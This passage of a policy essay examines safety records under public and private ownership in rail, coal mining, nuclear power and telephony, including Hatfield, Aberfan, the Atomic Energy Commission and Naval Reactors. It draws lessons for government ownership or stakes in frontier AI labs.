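All four types of accident were rarer than the trend predicted. The differences for individuals and for significant accidents are too large to put down to chance, but the other two could be due to chance. Collisions and derailments killed 59 people instead of the expected 40 or so, because a crash at Ladbroke Grove in west London killed 31 in 1999. One bad crash can change a ten-year total that much, so the excess is weak evidence against private ownership.

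Evans found no evidence that privatization made the railways less safe. The study can't show that privatization made them safer, because other things changed too. The government's Railway Inspectorate grew from about 35 staff in the 1980s to about 70 just before privatization. New equipment also mattered. Drivers who passed red signals used to cause about four fatal accidents a decade. After Ladbroke Grove, the railway finished installing a system that brakes trains that pass red signals, and the OECD report found no fatal accident of this kind in the following decade.

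Japan's national railway, which the government broke up and began to privatize in 1987, had a similar record. Train accidents had been falling by 5 percent a year before then, and afterward they stayed slightly below that trend, though the difference could be chance. Evans counted accidents, not deaths, so the 2005 Amagasaki derailment, which killed 107 people, counts the same as any other accident.

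British Rail was under pressure to save money even though it was publicly owned. In 1988 a crash at Clapham Junction in London killed 35 people. An inquiry traced it to a loose wire left by a signal technician who had taken one day off in 13 weeks. The inquiry also recommended automatic train protection, which stops a train when the driver ignores a signal. British Rail tried the equipment on two routes, but by 1995 the railway and the government had decided that installing it everywhere would cost too much for the number of lives it would save. The equipment would probably have prevented the later crash at Ladbroke Grove.

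### The Hatfield crash

On October 17, 2000, a rail broke into pieces under an express train traveling at 115 miles an hour near Hatfield, north of London. The crash killed four people and injured more than 70. Repeated pressure from train wheels had cracked the rail, a problem that British Rail's researchers had studied in the 1970s. In *Revisiting the causes of the Hatfield Rail Crash*, Kemp blames much of the accident on how the government had privatized the railway.

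Railtrack, the private company that owned the track, had passed much of British Rail's engineering knowledge to contractors. The job description for one of its quality standards managers required excellent knowledge of railway engineering safety, but the manager told investigators that he had none. Different companies owned the track, maintained it, owned the trains and ran them, and nobody was responsible for how the wheels and rails affected each other. In December 1999 a letter had warned that Railtrack's standards were not enough to guard against this kind of cracking.

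The rail was due for replacement a month after the crash. According to an opinion article from the Evatt Foundation, an Australian research group, Railtrack would probably have replaced it much sooner if it and the engineers had agreed on a time for the work during the busy summer. Railtrack's chief executive, Gerald Corbett, later told members of Parliament that "there is a conflict between performance and safety".

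This is the kind of cost cutting that Hart and colleagues expect from a private owner. Passengers couldn't see the cracks, and Railtrack's contracts didn't make anyone deal with them. *Are Britain's railways costing too much* (Smith, 2004) describes large savings in operating costs soon after privatization, followed by a reassessment after Hatfield of how much maintenance and renewal the network needed. Railtrack collapsed a year after the crash, and Network Rail, a company without shareholders, took over. Kemp reports that it replaced and ground rails more intensively than Railtrack or British Rail had, with a 200 percent increase in subsidy. Part of the earlier neglect therefore came from a shortage of money that had also affected the public railway.

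Evans accepts that Hatfield might not have happened under British Rail. But detailed accounts of crashes are biased against any reform, because people can study the accidents that occurred but not the ones the new system prevented. Kemp also concedes that British Rail never listed this type of cracking among the risks its train designers had to address.

Both studies can be right, because Railtrack's neglect caused a fatal crash while improvements elsewhere kept the total number of accidents below the old trend. Evans's figures also include three years after Hatfield, when spending was rising fast, so they don't show what would have happened if Railtrack had kept neglecting its rails. British governments have since begun to unite the railway under one public body, Great British Railways. Passenger Transport presents this as a partial remedy for the fragmentation behind Hatfield, though a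 single private company could also have ended that fragmentation.

### Deaths in nationalized coal mines

Britain's coal mines passed to a public corporation, the National Coal Board, on January 1, 1947. The death rates below come from ministers' answers in Hansard (1964), Hansard (1950) and Hansard (1988), which define mining slightly differently.

| Year | Deaths per 1,000 workers |
|---|---|
| 1937 | 1.07 |
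| 1945 | 0.75 |
| 1946 | 0.76 |
| 1947 (first year of public ownership) | 0.84 |
| 1948 | 0.62 |
| 1949 | 0.61 |
| 1957 | 0.54 |
| 1963 | 0.47 |
| 1970 | 0.30 |

Supporters of nationalization thought that falling accident figures proved their case. Hansard records a minister saying that 7,354 people died in the mines between 1938 and 1947 and 4,200 in the next ten years, and that the number of explosions killing more than five people fell from 22 to 12.

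A rough version of Evans's method gives a less favorable result. The death rate fell by about 3.7 percent a year between 1937 and 1946, under private owners and wartime controls. At that pace, it would have reached 0.40 in 1963 and 0.31 in 1970. The actual rates were 0.47 and 0.30, so the improvement continued at roughly the same pace under the Coal Board. Two years are weak evidence of a trend, and the sharp drop in 1948 may be partly due to the new owner. But 1947 was an unusually bad year, partly because an explosion at the William Pit in Cumberland killed 104 men.

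The Board could at least pay for modernization that hundreds of separate companies had struggled to afford. Its 1950 *Plan for Coal* called for £635 million of investment over 15 years. New machines kept some men away from dangerous work but created more dust, which can destroy miners' lungs over many years without adding to the accident figures. For *Reinvention or Renewal*, Johnston and McIvor interviewed 25 miners who had worked in coal dust. They found a wide gap between the Board's safety policies and what happened underground, even though the Board spent money on protection.

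Later figures look better for the Board. A former head of research at the miners' union told the campaign magazine Hazards that the Board's death rate had fallen to 0.10 per 1,000 by the late 1980s, less than a quarter of the rate in the privatized industry when he spoke. By the time he spoke, Britain had only a few thousand coal miners, so two or three deaths could change the yearly rate a lot. The comparison still suggests that public ownership was compatible with very low death rates, and that private owners did not continue the improvement.

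### Aberfan

Figures for miners' deaths don't include deaths among people living near the mines. On October 21, 1966, a heap of colliery waste slid down a mountainside into the Welsh village of Aberfan. It hit about twenty houses and part of a school and killed 144 people, 116 of them schoolchildren, according to Johnes and McLean's *The Political Aftermath of the Aberfan Disaster*. Earlier slides were a warning. Villagers knew that the Coal Board had been dumping waste over two springs since 1958, and the local council had complained about the danger to the school.

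The official tribunal on the Aberfan disaster found that the area's civil and mechanical engineers had failed to inspect the heap. The British Academy's *Lessons from the Aberfan disaster and its aftermath* recounts that the two were "at war" with each other, and that the mechanical engineer claimed to have checked the heap after the council complained, when he had not. In August 1967 the tribunal called the disaster "a terrifying tale of bungling ineptitude", citing clear warnings that were ignored and a lack of any direction from the top. It described the men involved as "decent men, led astray by foolishness or by ignorance", in a passage that a UK government summary reproduces.

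The Board had privately accepted liability before the hearings began but refused to admit this in public. Its chairman, Lord Robens, blamed "unknown springs". *Aberfan* (Petley, 2016) recounts that the Board's lawyer finally accepted the blame on the seventy-fourth day of the hearings.

None of the people responsible were prosecuted, dismissed or even demoted, according to Times Higher Education's *It's not too late to say sorry*. Robens offered to resign but made sure that ministers could not accept, and he kept his job. The Board ordered an inspection of all its waste heaps immediately after the disaster (Hansard, 1967), and Parliament passed a law on their safety in 1969. But the Board and ministers resisted removing the heaps that still stood above Aberfan. When they gave in, the government took £150,000 toward the cost from public donations to the victims.

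Aberfan fits the weakness that Hart and colleagues expect in public managers. The engineers did not stand to profit from neglecting the heap, but they had little to gain from inspecting it. Private owners have failed in the same way. In February 1972, a coal-waste dam collapsed at Buffalo Creek, West Virginia, and killed 125 people. The mine's owner called the flood an act of God. In both countries, miners had unions and safety laws to protect them, but the people who lived below the waste had much less protection. People outside a frontier lab are in a similar position, and transferring its shares to the treasury would not by itself give them any power over it.

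### Public electricity in Britain and France

Britain's Electricity Act of 1947 merged more than 500 local electricity suppliers into a national system in 1948. Local councils already owned most of them, so nationalization often replaced one public owner with another, and we can learn little from it about private ownership. The sale of the industry around 1990 offers a better comparison. One study compared electrical injuries before and after that sale, and gas explosions before and after the earlier sale of the gas industry. A review by Egan and colleagues, summarized in the OECD report, found no robust evidence that privatization had increased injuries in these or other industries. It did find more stress-related illness among workers after a privatization that cut jobs. The evidence is thin, because only 11 of 13,532 possibly relevant studies met the reviewers' standards.

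The British state still carried some of the largest risks of nuclear power after privatization. Investors would not buy Britain's nuclear plants in 1990, partly because nobody knew what it would cost to dismantle them. The government sold the newer ones in 1996 as British Energy, then had to rescue the company in 2002 when electricity prices fell.

France nationalized its electricity industry in 1946 and put most of it into a public company, Électricité de France (EDF). From the 1970s, EDF built 58 reactors of one basic type in a few standard designs, so it could train operators in the same methods and apply lessons from one plant to others. None of these reactors has melted down.

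Reactors built to a standard design can also share flaws. In late 2021 EDF found corrosion cracks in pipes in the safety systems at its Civaux plant. It shut down two similar reactors at Chooz as a precaution, although electricity prices were extremely high. Inspections and repairs then spread across the fleet while other reactors were closed for routine maintenance, and by late August 2022 more than half of EDF's 56 reactors were out of service. EDF's nuclear output fell by 23 percent that year, and the company lost €17.9 billion.

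The shutdowns count in favor of public ownership, since EDF accepted an enormous loss rather than run reactors that might be unsafe. But EDF had a strict regulator, and a private company might have done the same. To protect consumers from high prices, the government also made EDF sell more electricity cheaply to its competitors, which EDF said cost it about €8 billion. The state already owned about 84 percent of EDF, and in 2023 it bought the rest, partly to make it easier to build new reactors.

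A merged national lab could face a worse version of EDF's problem, because a single weakness could affect every hospital, bank and ministry that used its models. Having several labs with different models would reduce that risk, though attacks on one model can sometimes work on others.

### The Tennessee Valley Authority

The US government has owned the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a large power company, since 1933. In 1975 a worker at its Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks and set fire to the foam around some cables. The fire burned for about seven hours and disabled emergency cooling systems at one reactor, though operators kept its fuel covered with water. In 1985 TVA shut down all five of its working reactors because of safety and management problems. The first restarted in 1988 and the last in 2007.

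TVA hired a retired admiral to repair its nuclear program, but had to do so through a contractor because federal pay limits prevented it from offering a competitive salary. A public AI lab would face the same difficulty with its best safety researchers. TVA also invested badly. It planned 17 reactors and finished seven, after costs rose and demand for electricity grew much more slowly than it had forecast.

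The federally owned Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) has no private shareholders, but it has to cover its costs from sales, and its customers want low prices. In December 2008 a dike failed at its Kingston coal plant in Tennessee and released more than a billion gallons of wet coal ash, which covered about 300 acres of land and water. TVA's inspector general found that TVA had received warnings about the dikes since the 1980s and might have prevented the spill by acting on them. The cleanup cost more than $1 billion, which TVA recovered from its customers. Duke Energy, a private company, did little better. In 2014 it spilled up to 39,000 tons of coal ash into the Dan River in North Carolina after failing to inspect an old pipe.

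### What changed the accident rate

When ownership of British mines and of British and Japanese railways changed, death rates mostly continued on their existing trends, which were driven by better equipment and working methods. This suggests that ownership was not the main cause of accidents.

In the United States, by contrast, coal mines stayed private while enforcement changed. In December 1969 Congress passed a much tougher safety law, with compulsory inspections and fines. In 1970 about 1.8 of every 1,000 American coal miners died at work, six times the British rate. By 1980 the rate had fallen to about 0.5. More of the mining was at the surface by then, where it is safer, so the law doesn't explain the whole decline. But the rate fell much faster than British rates had under either private or public ownership.

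Safety also depended on funding, whoever owned the company. Network Rail could renew its track because the government paid for the work. A public lab would likewise depend on Congress for money, and legislators who wanted a new model would find it easier to cut a safety program than the computers needed to train it.

A government that nationalized a lab would have trouble telling whether it had become safer. Evans had 27 years of British Rail records to establish a trend, whereas the labs have only a short history of serious accidents. Counting smaller incidents would provide more data, but the OECD report warns that a rise in reported incidents may mean that staff have become more careful about reporting them. A government considering a takeover could start collecting records now, using the same definitions at every lab. It could also count attacks reported by outside victims, such as Hugging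 Face, since those numbers would depend less on a lab's willingness to report its own failures.

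## Can a government police a dangerous technology it owns or runs?

American coal mines became much safer after 1969, when Congress gave federal inspectors stronger powers over private owners. Inspectors would have a harder job at a government-owned lab, because they and the lab's managers would work for the same president and depend on the same Congress for money. Regulators of public waterworks, bomb factories and naval reactors have faced this problem for decades.

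### Do public facilities obey the rules?

Konisky and Teodoro (2015), in *When Governments Regulate Governments*, tested whether American environmental law works as well against public bodies as against companies. They expected it to work less well against public bodies. A company can usually pass the cost of a new filter on to its customers, whereas a public manager has to win political support for higher rates or taxes. The public manager also has less to fear from breaking the rules, because a fine takes money from the people the regulator is supposed to protect, and nobody believes a threat to close a town's only water supply. Public bodies also have allies in legislatures. The Tennessee Valley Authority, for example, lost in court when environmental law blocked its Tellico Dam, then got an exemption from Congress.

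Konisky and Teodoro used federal records on 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals covered by the Clean Air Act from 2000 to 2011, and on 4,277 water utilities covered by the Safe Drinking Water Act from 2010 to 2013. Public bodies owned about 11 percent of the power plants, 18 percent of the hospitals and 89 percent of the water utilities. The analysis adjusted for differences between states and years, and for factors such as facility size, past violations and local poverty.

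| Outcome | Public facilities compared with similar private ones | Could the difference be chance? |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking clean-air rules | 9% more likely | Unlikely |
| High-priority clean-air violations | 20% more likely | Unlikely |
| Drinking-water health violations | 14% more | Unlikely |
| Drinking-water monitoring violations | 29% more | Unlikely |
| Any penalty after a clean-air violation | 1% less likely | Yes |
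| A fine after a clean-air violation | 20% less likely | Unlikely |
| Formal action after a drinking-water violation | 3% less likely | Yes |

Some of these differences are small in practice. About 11 percent of the power plants and hospitals broke clean-air rules in a typical year, so a 9 percent increase means roughly one more violator in every hundred facilities. The largest gap was in monitoring violations, such as failing to take water samples or to report the results on time. Such violations depend mostly on management, whereas a health violation may come from a polluted river. This matters for AI because inspectors would rely heavily on a lab's own tests and reports.

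The evidence on punishment is weaker, since only the difference in fines is clear. When Konisky and Teodoro added other kinds of large air polluters, public facilities still had more violations, but the difference could have been due to chance. Public hospitals and utilities may also take on work that private ones avoid, and statistical adjustments can't fully correct for that. Konisky warned against simplistic conclusions, according to Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015). But a national AI lab would have much more powerful allies than a town waterworks, so the study may understate the problem.

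Teodoro and Konisky (2015), in *Environmental Regulation*, suggest remedies that include subsidies for compliance and more openness about its costs. Congress could subsidize compliance at a public lab by appropriating money that managers may spend only on safety, though PG&E's record shows that somebody would have to check the spending.

### The Atomic Energy Commission's two jobs

From 1954, one federal agency had to regulate the nuclear power industry while trying to create it. The Atomic Energy Act of that year required the Atomic Energy Commission to keep making weapons, promote private nuclear power and protect the public from radiation, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which later took over the job of protecting the public.

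The dispute over emergency cooling did the most to discredit the Atomic Energy Commission. Water carries heat away from a reactor's fuel. If a large pipe broke and the water escaped, the fuel would stay hot enough to melt even after the reactor had shut down, unless an emergency system quickly flooded it. In the 1960s experts realized that in the larger reactors then on order, melted fuel might break through the containment building, the last barrier between the fuel and the public, so safety depended heavily on an emergency cooling system that the Commission had barely tested.

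A test reactor planned for Idaho kept falling behind schedule. The Atomic Energy Commission moved money from it and from other safety research to the breeder reactor, a design that produces more fuel than it uses, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's history. *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety*, a 1970s chapter sympathetic to the critics, cites a report in *Science* magazine that $12 million, or 8.5 percent of the money Congress provided for reactor safety research from 1965 to 1968, went to other purposes or stayed unspent.

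In late 1970, researchers in Idaho tested emergency cooling on a model core 9 inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor. About 90 percent of the emergency water flowed out through the broken pipe without reaching the core. Such a small model couldn't prove that real systems would fail, but the computer programs used to design those systems had not predicted the result. The Commission kept the tests from the public and even from the congressional committee that oversaw it. Utilities wanted licenses faster, and the Commission's chairman was asking President Nixon to support the breeder reactor.

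In June 1971 the Commission issued interim standards for emergency cooling after a hurried review. According to the critics' chapter, every reactor running or awaiting a license could meet them, but according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's history, some would have had to reduce their power. The same month, the Commission canceled experiments at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in which fuel rods had begun to swell and burst hundreds of degrees below the temperature the standards allowed.

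Public hearings began in January 1972 and lasted 135 days. The Union of Concerned Scientists, based at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, challenged the standards using internal memos that the Commission released under threat of a lawsuit. Two of the Commission's specialists, Morris Rosen and Robert Colmar, had warned before the standards came out that nobody could predict the cooling system's performance well enough to license reactors. An Oak Ridge scientist read out the names of 28 colleagues with similar doubts. Norman Lauben, who had helped write the standards, testified that approved systems might fail if one uncertain number were 20 percent lower. The head of the task force disagreed but admitted that Lauben understood the question better.

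The hearings also showed how the Commission had kept such doubts quiet. Curtis Haire, who managed safety research in Idaho, testified that Milton Shaw's reactor development division had made his laboratory remove almost all discussion of what the failed tests might mean for real reactors. Shaw accepted the word "censoring" and said reports should contain facts, not speculation. A list of hints for the Commission's witnesses included "Never disagree with established policy." Rosen and Haire both ended up in other jobs, although officials denied punishing Haire.

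In its defense, the Commission had often imposed safety rules over the industry's objections, and after 22,000 pages of testimony the final cooling standards differed from the interim ones in only a few respects, though important ones. Its technical judgment may have been roughly right, but it had cut the research that could have settled the question, because bad results threatened the industry it was promoting. An agency that ran an AI lab and also wanted to beat China would have a similar reason to stop testing a model when the results became unfavorable.

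President Ford signed a law on October 11, 1974, that divided the Commission into the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for safety, and an energy research agency that became part of the Department of Energy in 1977 (see Wellock and Boyle (2025), *Atomic Fission*). Safety was one motive, but during the oil crisis Nixon had also wanted an agency that could license reactors faster. The new regulator had no reactor program to protect, but a reactor at Three Mile Island still partially melted down four years after the agency opened. The emergency cooling started as designed, but the operators misread their instruments and reduced it to a trickle.

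### Weapons plants that inspected themselves

The nuclear weapons plants stayed outside the new regulator's authority. Private contractors ran them for the government, which set the production targets, judged whether the plants were safe and kept most of the evidence secret.

The Hanford plant in Washington state made plutonium by dissolving used reactor fuel, which released radioactive iodine. Iodine-131 collects in the thyroid, and children living downwind took it in with their milk. It loses half its radioactivity every eight days, so the simplest precaution was to let the fuel sit before dissolving it. A quarter of the iodine remains after 16 days, and less than one part in 2,000 after 90 days. Under wartime pressure for plutonium, Hanford often dissolved the fuel too soon. It released roughly 730,000 curies of iodine-131 between 1944 and 1951, compared with about 20 from Three Mile Island.

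In December 1949 the plant deliberately dissolved fuel that had cooled for only about 16 days, apparently to practice detecting Soviet plutonium factories from the air. This test, known as the Green Run, released around 8,000 curies. People living nearby learned of it in 1986, when the Department of Energy published thousands of pages of old records. A federal study later found no link between residents' estimated doses and thyroid disease, but the doses were hard to reconstruct after 40 years. Residents could not take precautions at the time because the release was secret.

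At Rocky Flats, near Denver, the contractor Rockwell International made plutonium parts for bombs. On June 6, 1989, agents from the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency raided the plant for evidence of environmental crimes. Rockwell pleaded guilty in 1992 and paid $18.5 million, less than the Department of Energy had paid it in bonuses for running the plant. The department had been paying Rockwell for production while another part of the government investigated the company's methods.

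The raid was possible because outside law had begun to apply to the weapons plants. In 1984 a federal court had rejected the department's claim that its Oak Ridge weapons plant was exempt from hazardous-waste law. But in April 1992 the Supreme Court decided that states could not fine the department for past violations of two environmental laws. Congress amended one of those laws that October to allow such fines.

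Cleaning up Rocky Flats took until 2005 and cost about $7 billion. The Department of Energy estimates that future cleanup across all its sites will cost more than $500 billion. Neither the managers of the 1940s and 1950s nor the contractors would ever have to pay these costs, and the managers met their targets partly by leaving them to taxpayers who were not yet born.

In 1988 Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent panel of up to five experts. The board can enter the Energy Department's defense nuclear plants, read secret documents and make recommendations, which the energy secretary must publicly accept or reject. It can't fine anyone or close a plant. In 2018 the department issued an order that restricted the board's access to information and staff. Congress responded the next year by strengthening the board's legal right to both.

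A similar board could examine secret training runs at a national lab, and its members could hold security clearances without working for the project. But it would need more power than this one has, because a secretary may take months to answer a recommendation about a leaking tank, and a training run could be over by then. The board would need authority to halt a run until it had an answer.

### The Navy's reactors

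The US Navy's reactor program is also a government operation that largely oversees itself, often in secret, and its record is far better. Naval Reactors (2025), the office in charge, reports 97 working reactors and more than 7,600 reactor-years of experience (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). Williams (2026) writes in *Hyman Rickover and the Legacy of Naval Nuclear Propulsion* that no American naval vessel has had a reactor accident or a radioactive release that harmed people or the environment. Williams once served on submarines and now runs the agency that helps support the program, so this is an insider's assessment.

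The Navy's lack of meltdowns is, alone, weaker evidence than it seems. American commercial reactors have had one partial meltdown, at Three Mile Island, in roughly 5,000 reactor-years. At that rate, the expected number of Navy meltdowns by now would be about 1.5, with a 22 percent chance of none. Naval reactors are also much smaller, though they have to work in harsher conditions.

The record also leaves out the submarine *Thresher*, which sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard. Investigators thought a leak had probably caused an electrical fault that shut down the reactor, leaving the submarine without the power to drive itself to the surface. The reactor harmed nobody directly, but a shutdown meant to protect it may have helped sink the submarine. The Navy then changed its procedures so that crews could restore power faster.

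A comparison with the Soviet navy makes a better case for the American program. The Soviet navy also belonged to a state, worked in secret and was racing to put reactors to sea. In 1961 the reactor on the submarine K-19 lost its coolant, and eight men died of radiation within weeks. In 1985 an explosion during refueling near Vladivostok killed ten. Both navies were state-owned and driven by rivalry, so something else must explain the difference in their safety records.

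Admirers of the Navy's reactor safety usually credit the system that Admiral Hyman Rickover built and ran for more than three decades. Fleet commanders decide where a submarine goes, but Naval Reactors designs its reactor and sets the operating rules. The program also trains every nuclear operator in the fleet, and its director still interviews hundreds of officer candidates in person, according to Houston's Senate testimony, *Statement of Admiral William Houston* (2026). Rickover wanted reactors "so safe that I would be happy to have my son operating it". He also held that sharing responsibility did not reduce anyone's own portion, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Access anywhere, anytime* (2026).

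A 1982 executive order, reproduced by the Reagan Library (1982), protects the director's position. The director must have a technical background in naval reactors and serves for eight years, leading the program in both the Navy and the Department of Energy. Ending the term early requires the agreement of both departments' secretaries, so an admiral who wants to move faster can't easily remove a director who objects. The U.S. Code's *Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program* (2025) keeps these rules in force until a law changes them.

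The same office also has to dispose of what it builds. Houston put its environmental liabilities at about $7 billion, a small fraction of the department's total. Crews live a short walk from the reactor, and one serious accident could close foreign ports to every nuclear ship in the fleet. In the spending model, this means the Navy bears an unusually large share of the loss.

Discipline from the top did not work as well elsewhere. Milton Shaw, whose division censored the Idaho safety reports, had worked for Rickover and brought his demanding style to the Atomic Energy Commission. But Shaw was responsible both for developing a new kind of reactor and for research that might cast doubt on the existing ones, and he did not welcome disagreement, whereas Rickover, according to Williams, detested answers meant to please him. Long tenure also has dangers. In 1985 the Navy censured Rickover for accepting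 tens of thousands of dollars' worth of gifts from General Dynamics, which built submarines for the Navy.

### Could a national AI project copy the Navy?

A national AI project could copy the legal arrangements most easily. Congress could create a safety office whose head had technical expertise, served a fixed term and could stop a training run without permission from the people in charge of the model. After the space shuttle *Columbia* broke up in 2003, investigators recommended something similar for NASA, which also judged the safety of its own work. They cited the Navy's reactor and submarine-safety programs as examples.

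Technical authority would be harder to separate from daily operations at an AI lab than on a nuclear submarine. A submarine captain doesn't redesign the reactor, but the researchers who train a model keep changing it, and they often understand it best. The safety office would need enough first-rate researchers of its own to challenge them.

Strict training would suit security and containment work better than alignment. Naval operators learn on working reactors, and their examiners know the right answers because the physics is well understood. A project could train staff to the same standard in isolating test systems or protecting a model from theft. Alignment researchers do not yet have agreed answers, so nobody could write a reliable examination for them.

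The Navy also has more time than a lab would. Work on the Columbia-class submarine began in the 2010 fiscal year and construction in 2021, and its reactor design took more than a decade and a half to finish. Engineers cut open used reactor cores to compare their condition with what the designers predicted. A lab could do something similar by recording its predictions of a new model's abilities and behavior before each training run, then having the safety office investigate every surprise. If the next model was due in a few months, though, the lab might not have time to learn from the findings.

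Any organization can make someone personally responsible for a decision, but that person must have the power to refuse. A named official could sign each decision to train or release a model, but this would not protect anyone if the president could immediately dismiss an official who refused.

### When the government owns shares in a lab

A government can have an interest in a lab's success without running it. In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had suggested giving the government a 5 percent stake, worth $42.6 billion at its March valuation. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government*, adds that the talks were at an early stage, the government might take similar stakes in other AI developers, and the plan might need an act of Congress. President Trump had said in June that such an arrangement "could be a beautiful thing".

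In the newsletter essay *The Shareholder's Brake*, Scenarica argues that owning shares in an AI lab would make the government a worse regulator, because it would lose money whenever it held a model back. Scenarica imagines a six-month delay that reduces OpenAI's value by 10 percent. A 5 percent shareholder would lose about $4.3 billion (the essay's figure, "more than two billion dollars", is too low), and whoever managed the public's shares would have a duty to argue against the delay. Nat Purser of Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, similarly worries that the government would become less willing to enforce safety rules that lowered the value of its investment.

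Investors don't always treat a delay at an AI lab as a disaster. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only about twenty partners at first, at the White House's request, and later paused frontier training twice. Its reported valuation still rose from $852 billion in March to about $1.4 trillion by the end of September, though it might have risen more without the delays.

The government already has a financial interest in the labs through taxes. If OpenAI's value fell by $85 billion because investors expected lower profits, federal tax revenue, at 21 percent of profits, would fall by about $23 billion over the years. That is more than five times the loss on the shares. Scenarica prefers Anthropic's proposal to tax the AI industry and pay the public a dividend, because it thinks a government that only collects taxes can still say no. The main difference between owning shares and collecting taxes seems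 to be that anyone can check a listed company's share price each morning, while the lost tax revenue isn't visible in that way.

Defenders of a small stake can argue convincingly that a $4.3 billion loss is trivial to the government as a whole, which spends about $7 trillion a year and whose officials care far more about security, jobs and elections. The argument is weaker for the people who manage the stake and for politicians who want credit for it. Trump has boasted about the gains on the government's Intel shares. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, has proposed taking 50 percent of large AI companies and paying every American a yearly dividend. Under that plan, the loss in Scenarica's example would be about $43 billion, and voters would see it in their own payments. Alaska pays its residents a similar dividend from oil money, and when Governor Bill Walker halved it in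 2016, the decision dominated the state's politics for years.

The form of the stake also matters. Suppose a delay costs OpenAI $85 billion in value, but nine-tenths of its lost business goes to other American labs, so the country loses only $8.5 billion. Suppose the delay also lowers the chance of a $1 trillion disaster, which would wipe out OpenAI, by 2 percentage points.

| Who decides | Cost of the delay | Expected loss avoided | Decision |
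|---|---|---|---|
| A regulator who counts everyone's losses | $8.5 billion | $20 billion | Delay |
| A fund that owns 5% of OpenAI alone | $4.3 billion | $0.9 billion | Release |
| A fund that owns 5% of every American lab | $0.4 billion | $0.9 billion or more | Delay |

A fund with equal stakes in all the labs has little reason to favor one of them. Sam Altman has floated such an arrangement, in which each leading company would give up 5 percent, according to *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026). The fund could accept restrictions on one dangerous model because rivals in which it also held shares could gain the lost business. But it would be reluctant to see the government slow every lab at once, because it would lose on all its shares.

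State-owned EDF accepted huge losses for safety in 2022, but its regulator was not responsible for its profits. The US government is much looser about taking stakes in companies. The Pentagon has bought stakes in several of its own suppliers without stating a legal basis, according to *Assessing the Legal Bases for the Defense Department's Equity Stakes* (Press, 2026). If it did the same with an AI lab, one department could be the lab's shareholder, its customer and a judge of whether its models were safe to use.

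The government could avoid much of this conflict by holding a veto instead of a claim on profits. It already has a "golden share" in U.S. Steel, which lets it block plant closures and some other decisions. That share mostly protects production, but a golden share in an AI lab could let officials block a training run or a release. The government would lose no money on its stake by using the veto, though officials might still hesitate if a Chinese lab was about to release a better model.

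## What does state control do to innovation and safety research?

Nobody yet knows how to make much more capable AI models reliably safe, so a government that takes control of a lab must consider research as well as accidents. Control may change how quickly the lab improves its models, how much safety research it does, and how much of that research it publishes. A policy can help one of these and harm another. The Bell System, the regulated monopoly that ran most American telephones until 1984, paid for some of the best research of the twentieth century while keeping other people's inventions off its network.

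### How telephone customers paid for Bell Labs

*How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) reports that in 1956 the Bell System, made up of the American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T) and its subsidiaries, controlled 98 percent of the country's long-distance telephone facilities and 85 percent of its local ones. The system's local companies bought their equipment from a sister company, Western Electric, which relied on research by Bell Labs, also part of the system.

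Customers paid for this research through their telephone bills. *Research Support for the Power Industry*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes it as "quietly buried" in telephone rates. The local companies gave AT&T a share of their revenue, which partly funded basic research, and Western Electric included the cost of developing equipment in its prices. New equipment could also go into the rate base and earn a return, so Bell benefited from the bias toward capital that Averch and Johnson described.

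In 1950 Bell Labs employed 6,000 people, about a third of them scientists and engineers. Its managers supported work in fields from chemistry to psychology because they couldn't predict which would help with telephones, and a company that large could probably use a discovery somewhere. Bell's researchers invented the transistor in 1947 and the solar cell in 1954. They also published a great deal, including Claude Shannon's mathematical theory of information in 1948.

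Other protected monopolies did much less research than Bell. American electric utilities in the 1990s spent as little as 0.2 percent of sales on research, compared with 8 to 10 percent in the telecommunications, computer and drug industries. Cohen and Sanyal (2005), in *Deregulation, Restructuring and Changing R&D Paradigms in the US Electric Utility Industry*, call research "essentially costless and riskless" for a regulated utility, as long as its commission approved the expense. But the utility had little to gain, because the commission would probably pass any large saving on to customers. Bell had a better reason to look for inventions because it made its own equipment and could put them to use.

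### What Bell kept off the network

Bell's rules allowed customers to attach only Bell-supplied equipment to their telephones. The rules barred the Hush-a-Phone, a cup that snapped onto the mouthpiece so that people nearby couldn't overhear a call. Bell argued that the cup made callers harder to understand, and in 1955 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) agreed that it harmed the telephone service. An appeals court overruled the FCC the next year, holding that customers could use their telephones in ways that were "privately beneficial without being publicly detrimental".

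The Carterfone, invented by Texas businessman Thomas Carter, let someone on a two-way radio talk to someone on a telephone. The user rested the telephone's handset in a cradle, so the device had no electrical connection to Bell's lines. Bell forbade it anyway until the FCC struck down the ban in 1968.

Bell defended its rules against outside equipment partly on safety grounds. The concern was reasonable, because badly made equipment could send a dangerous voltage down a line and injure a repair worker, but Bell was judging its competitors' products. After 1968 it still required customers who connected outside equipment to rent a protective device from Bell. In the 1970s the FCC replaced this requirement with technical standards that any manufacturer could meet. A monopoly lab could make Bell's argument against outside software, or against researchers who wanted to test its models for hidden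 flaws. Published standards would address the real dangers without letting the lab decide which software and researchers to allow.

Bell also held back its own inventions. In the early 1930s a Bell Labs engineer, Clarence Hickman, built an answering machine that recorded messages on magnetic tape, but Bell did not offer it to the public. The historian Mark Clark studied the company's records and found that managers feared people would use the telephone less if someone could record what they said.

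Bell protected its business with its power to withhold inventions, and since it published little about the work, outsiders couldn't judge whether its reasons were good. The same could happen at an AI lab, though some people would like a lab to have this power because a company without rivals is free to keep a dangerous invention to itself.

### Opening Bell's patents

In 1949 the Justice Department sued to separate Western Electric from AT&T, accusing AT&T of shutting competitors out of the equipment market. The Defense Department, which relied on Bell Labs for military research, lobbied hard for the company. Defense Secretary Charles Wilson wrote that a separation would be "contrary to the vital interests of our nation". The case ended in January 1956 with an order that let AT&T keep Western Electric but confined the company to telecommunications. AT&T also had to license its 7,820 existing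 patents free of charge to nearly anyone who asked.

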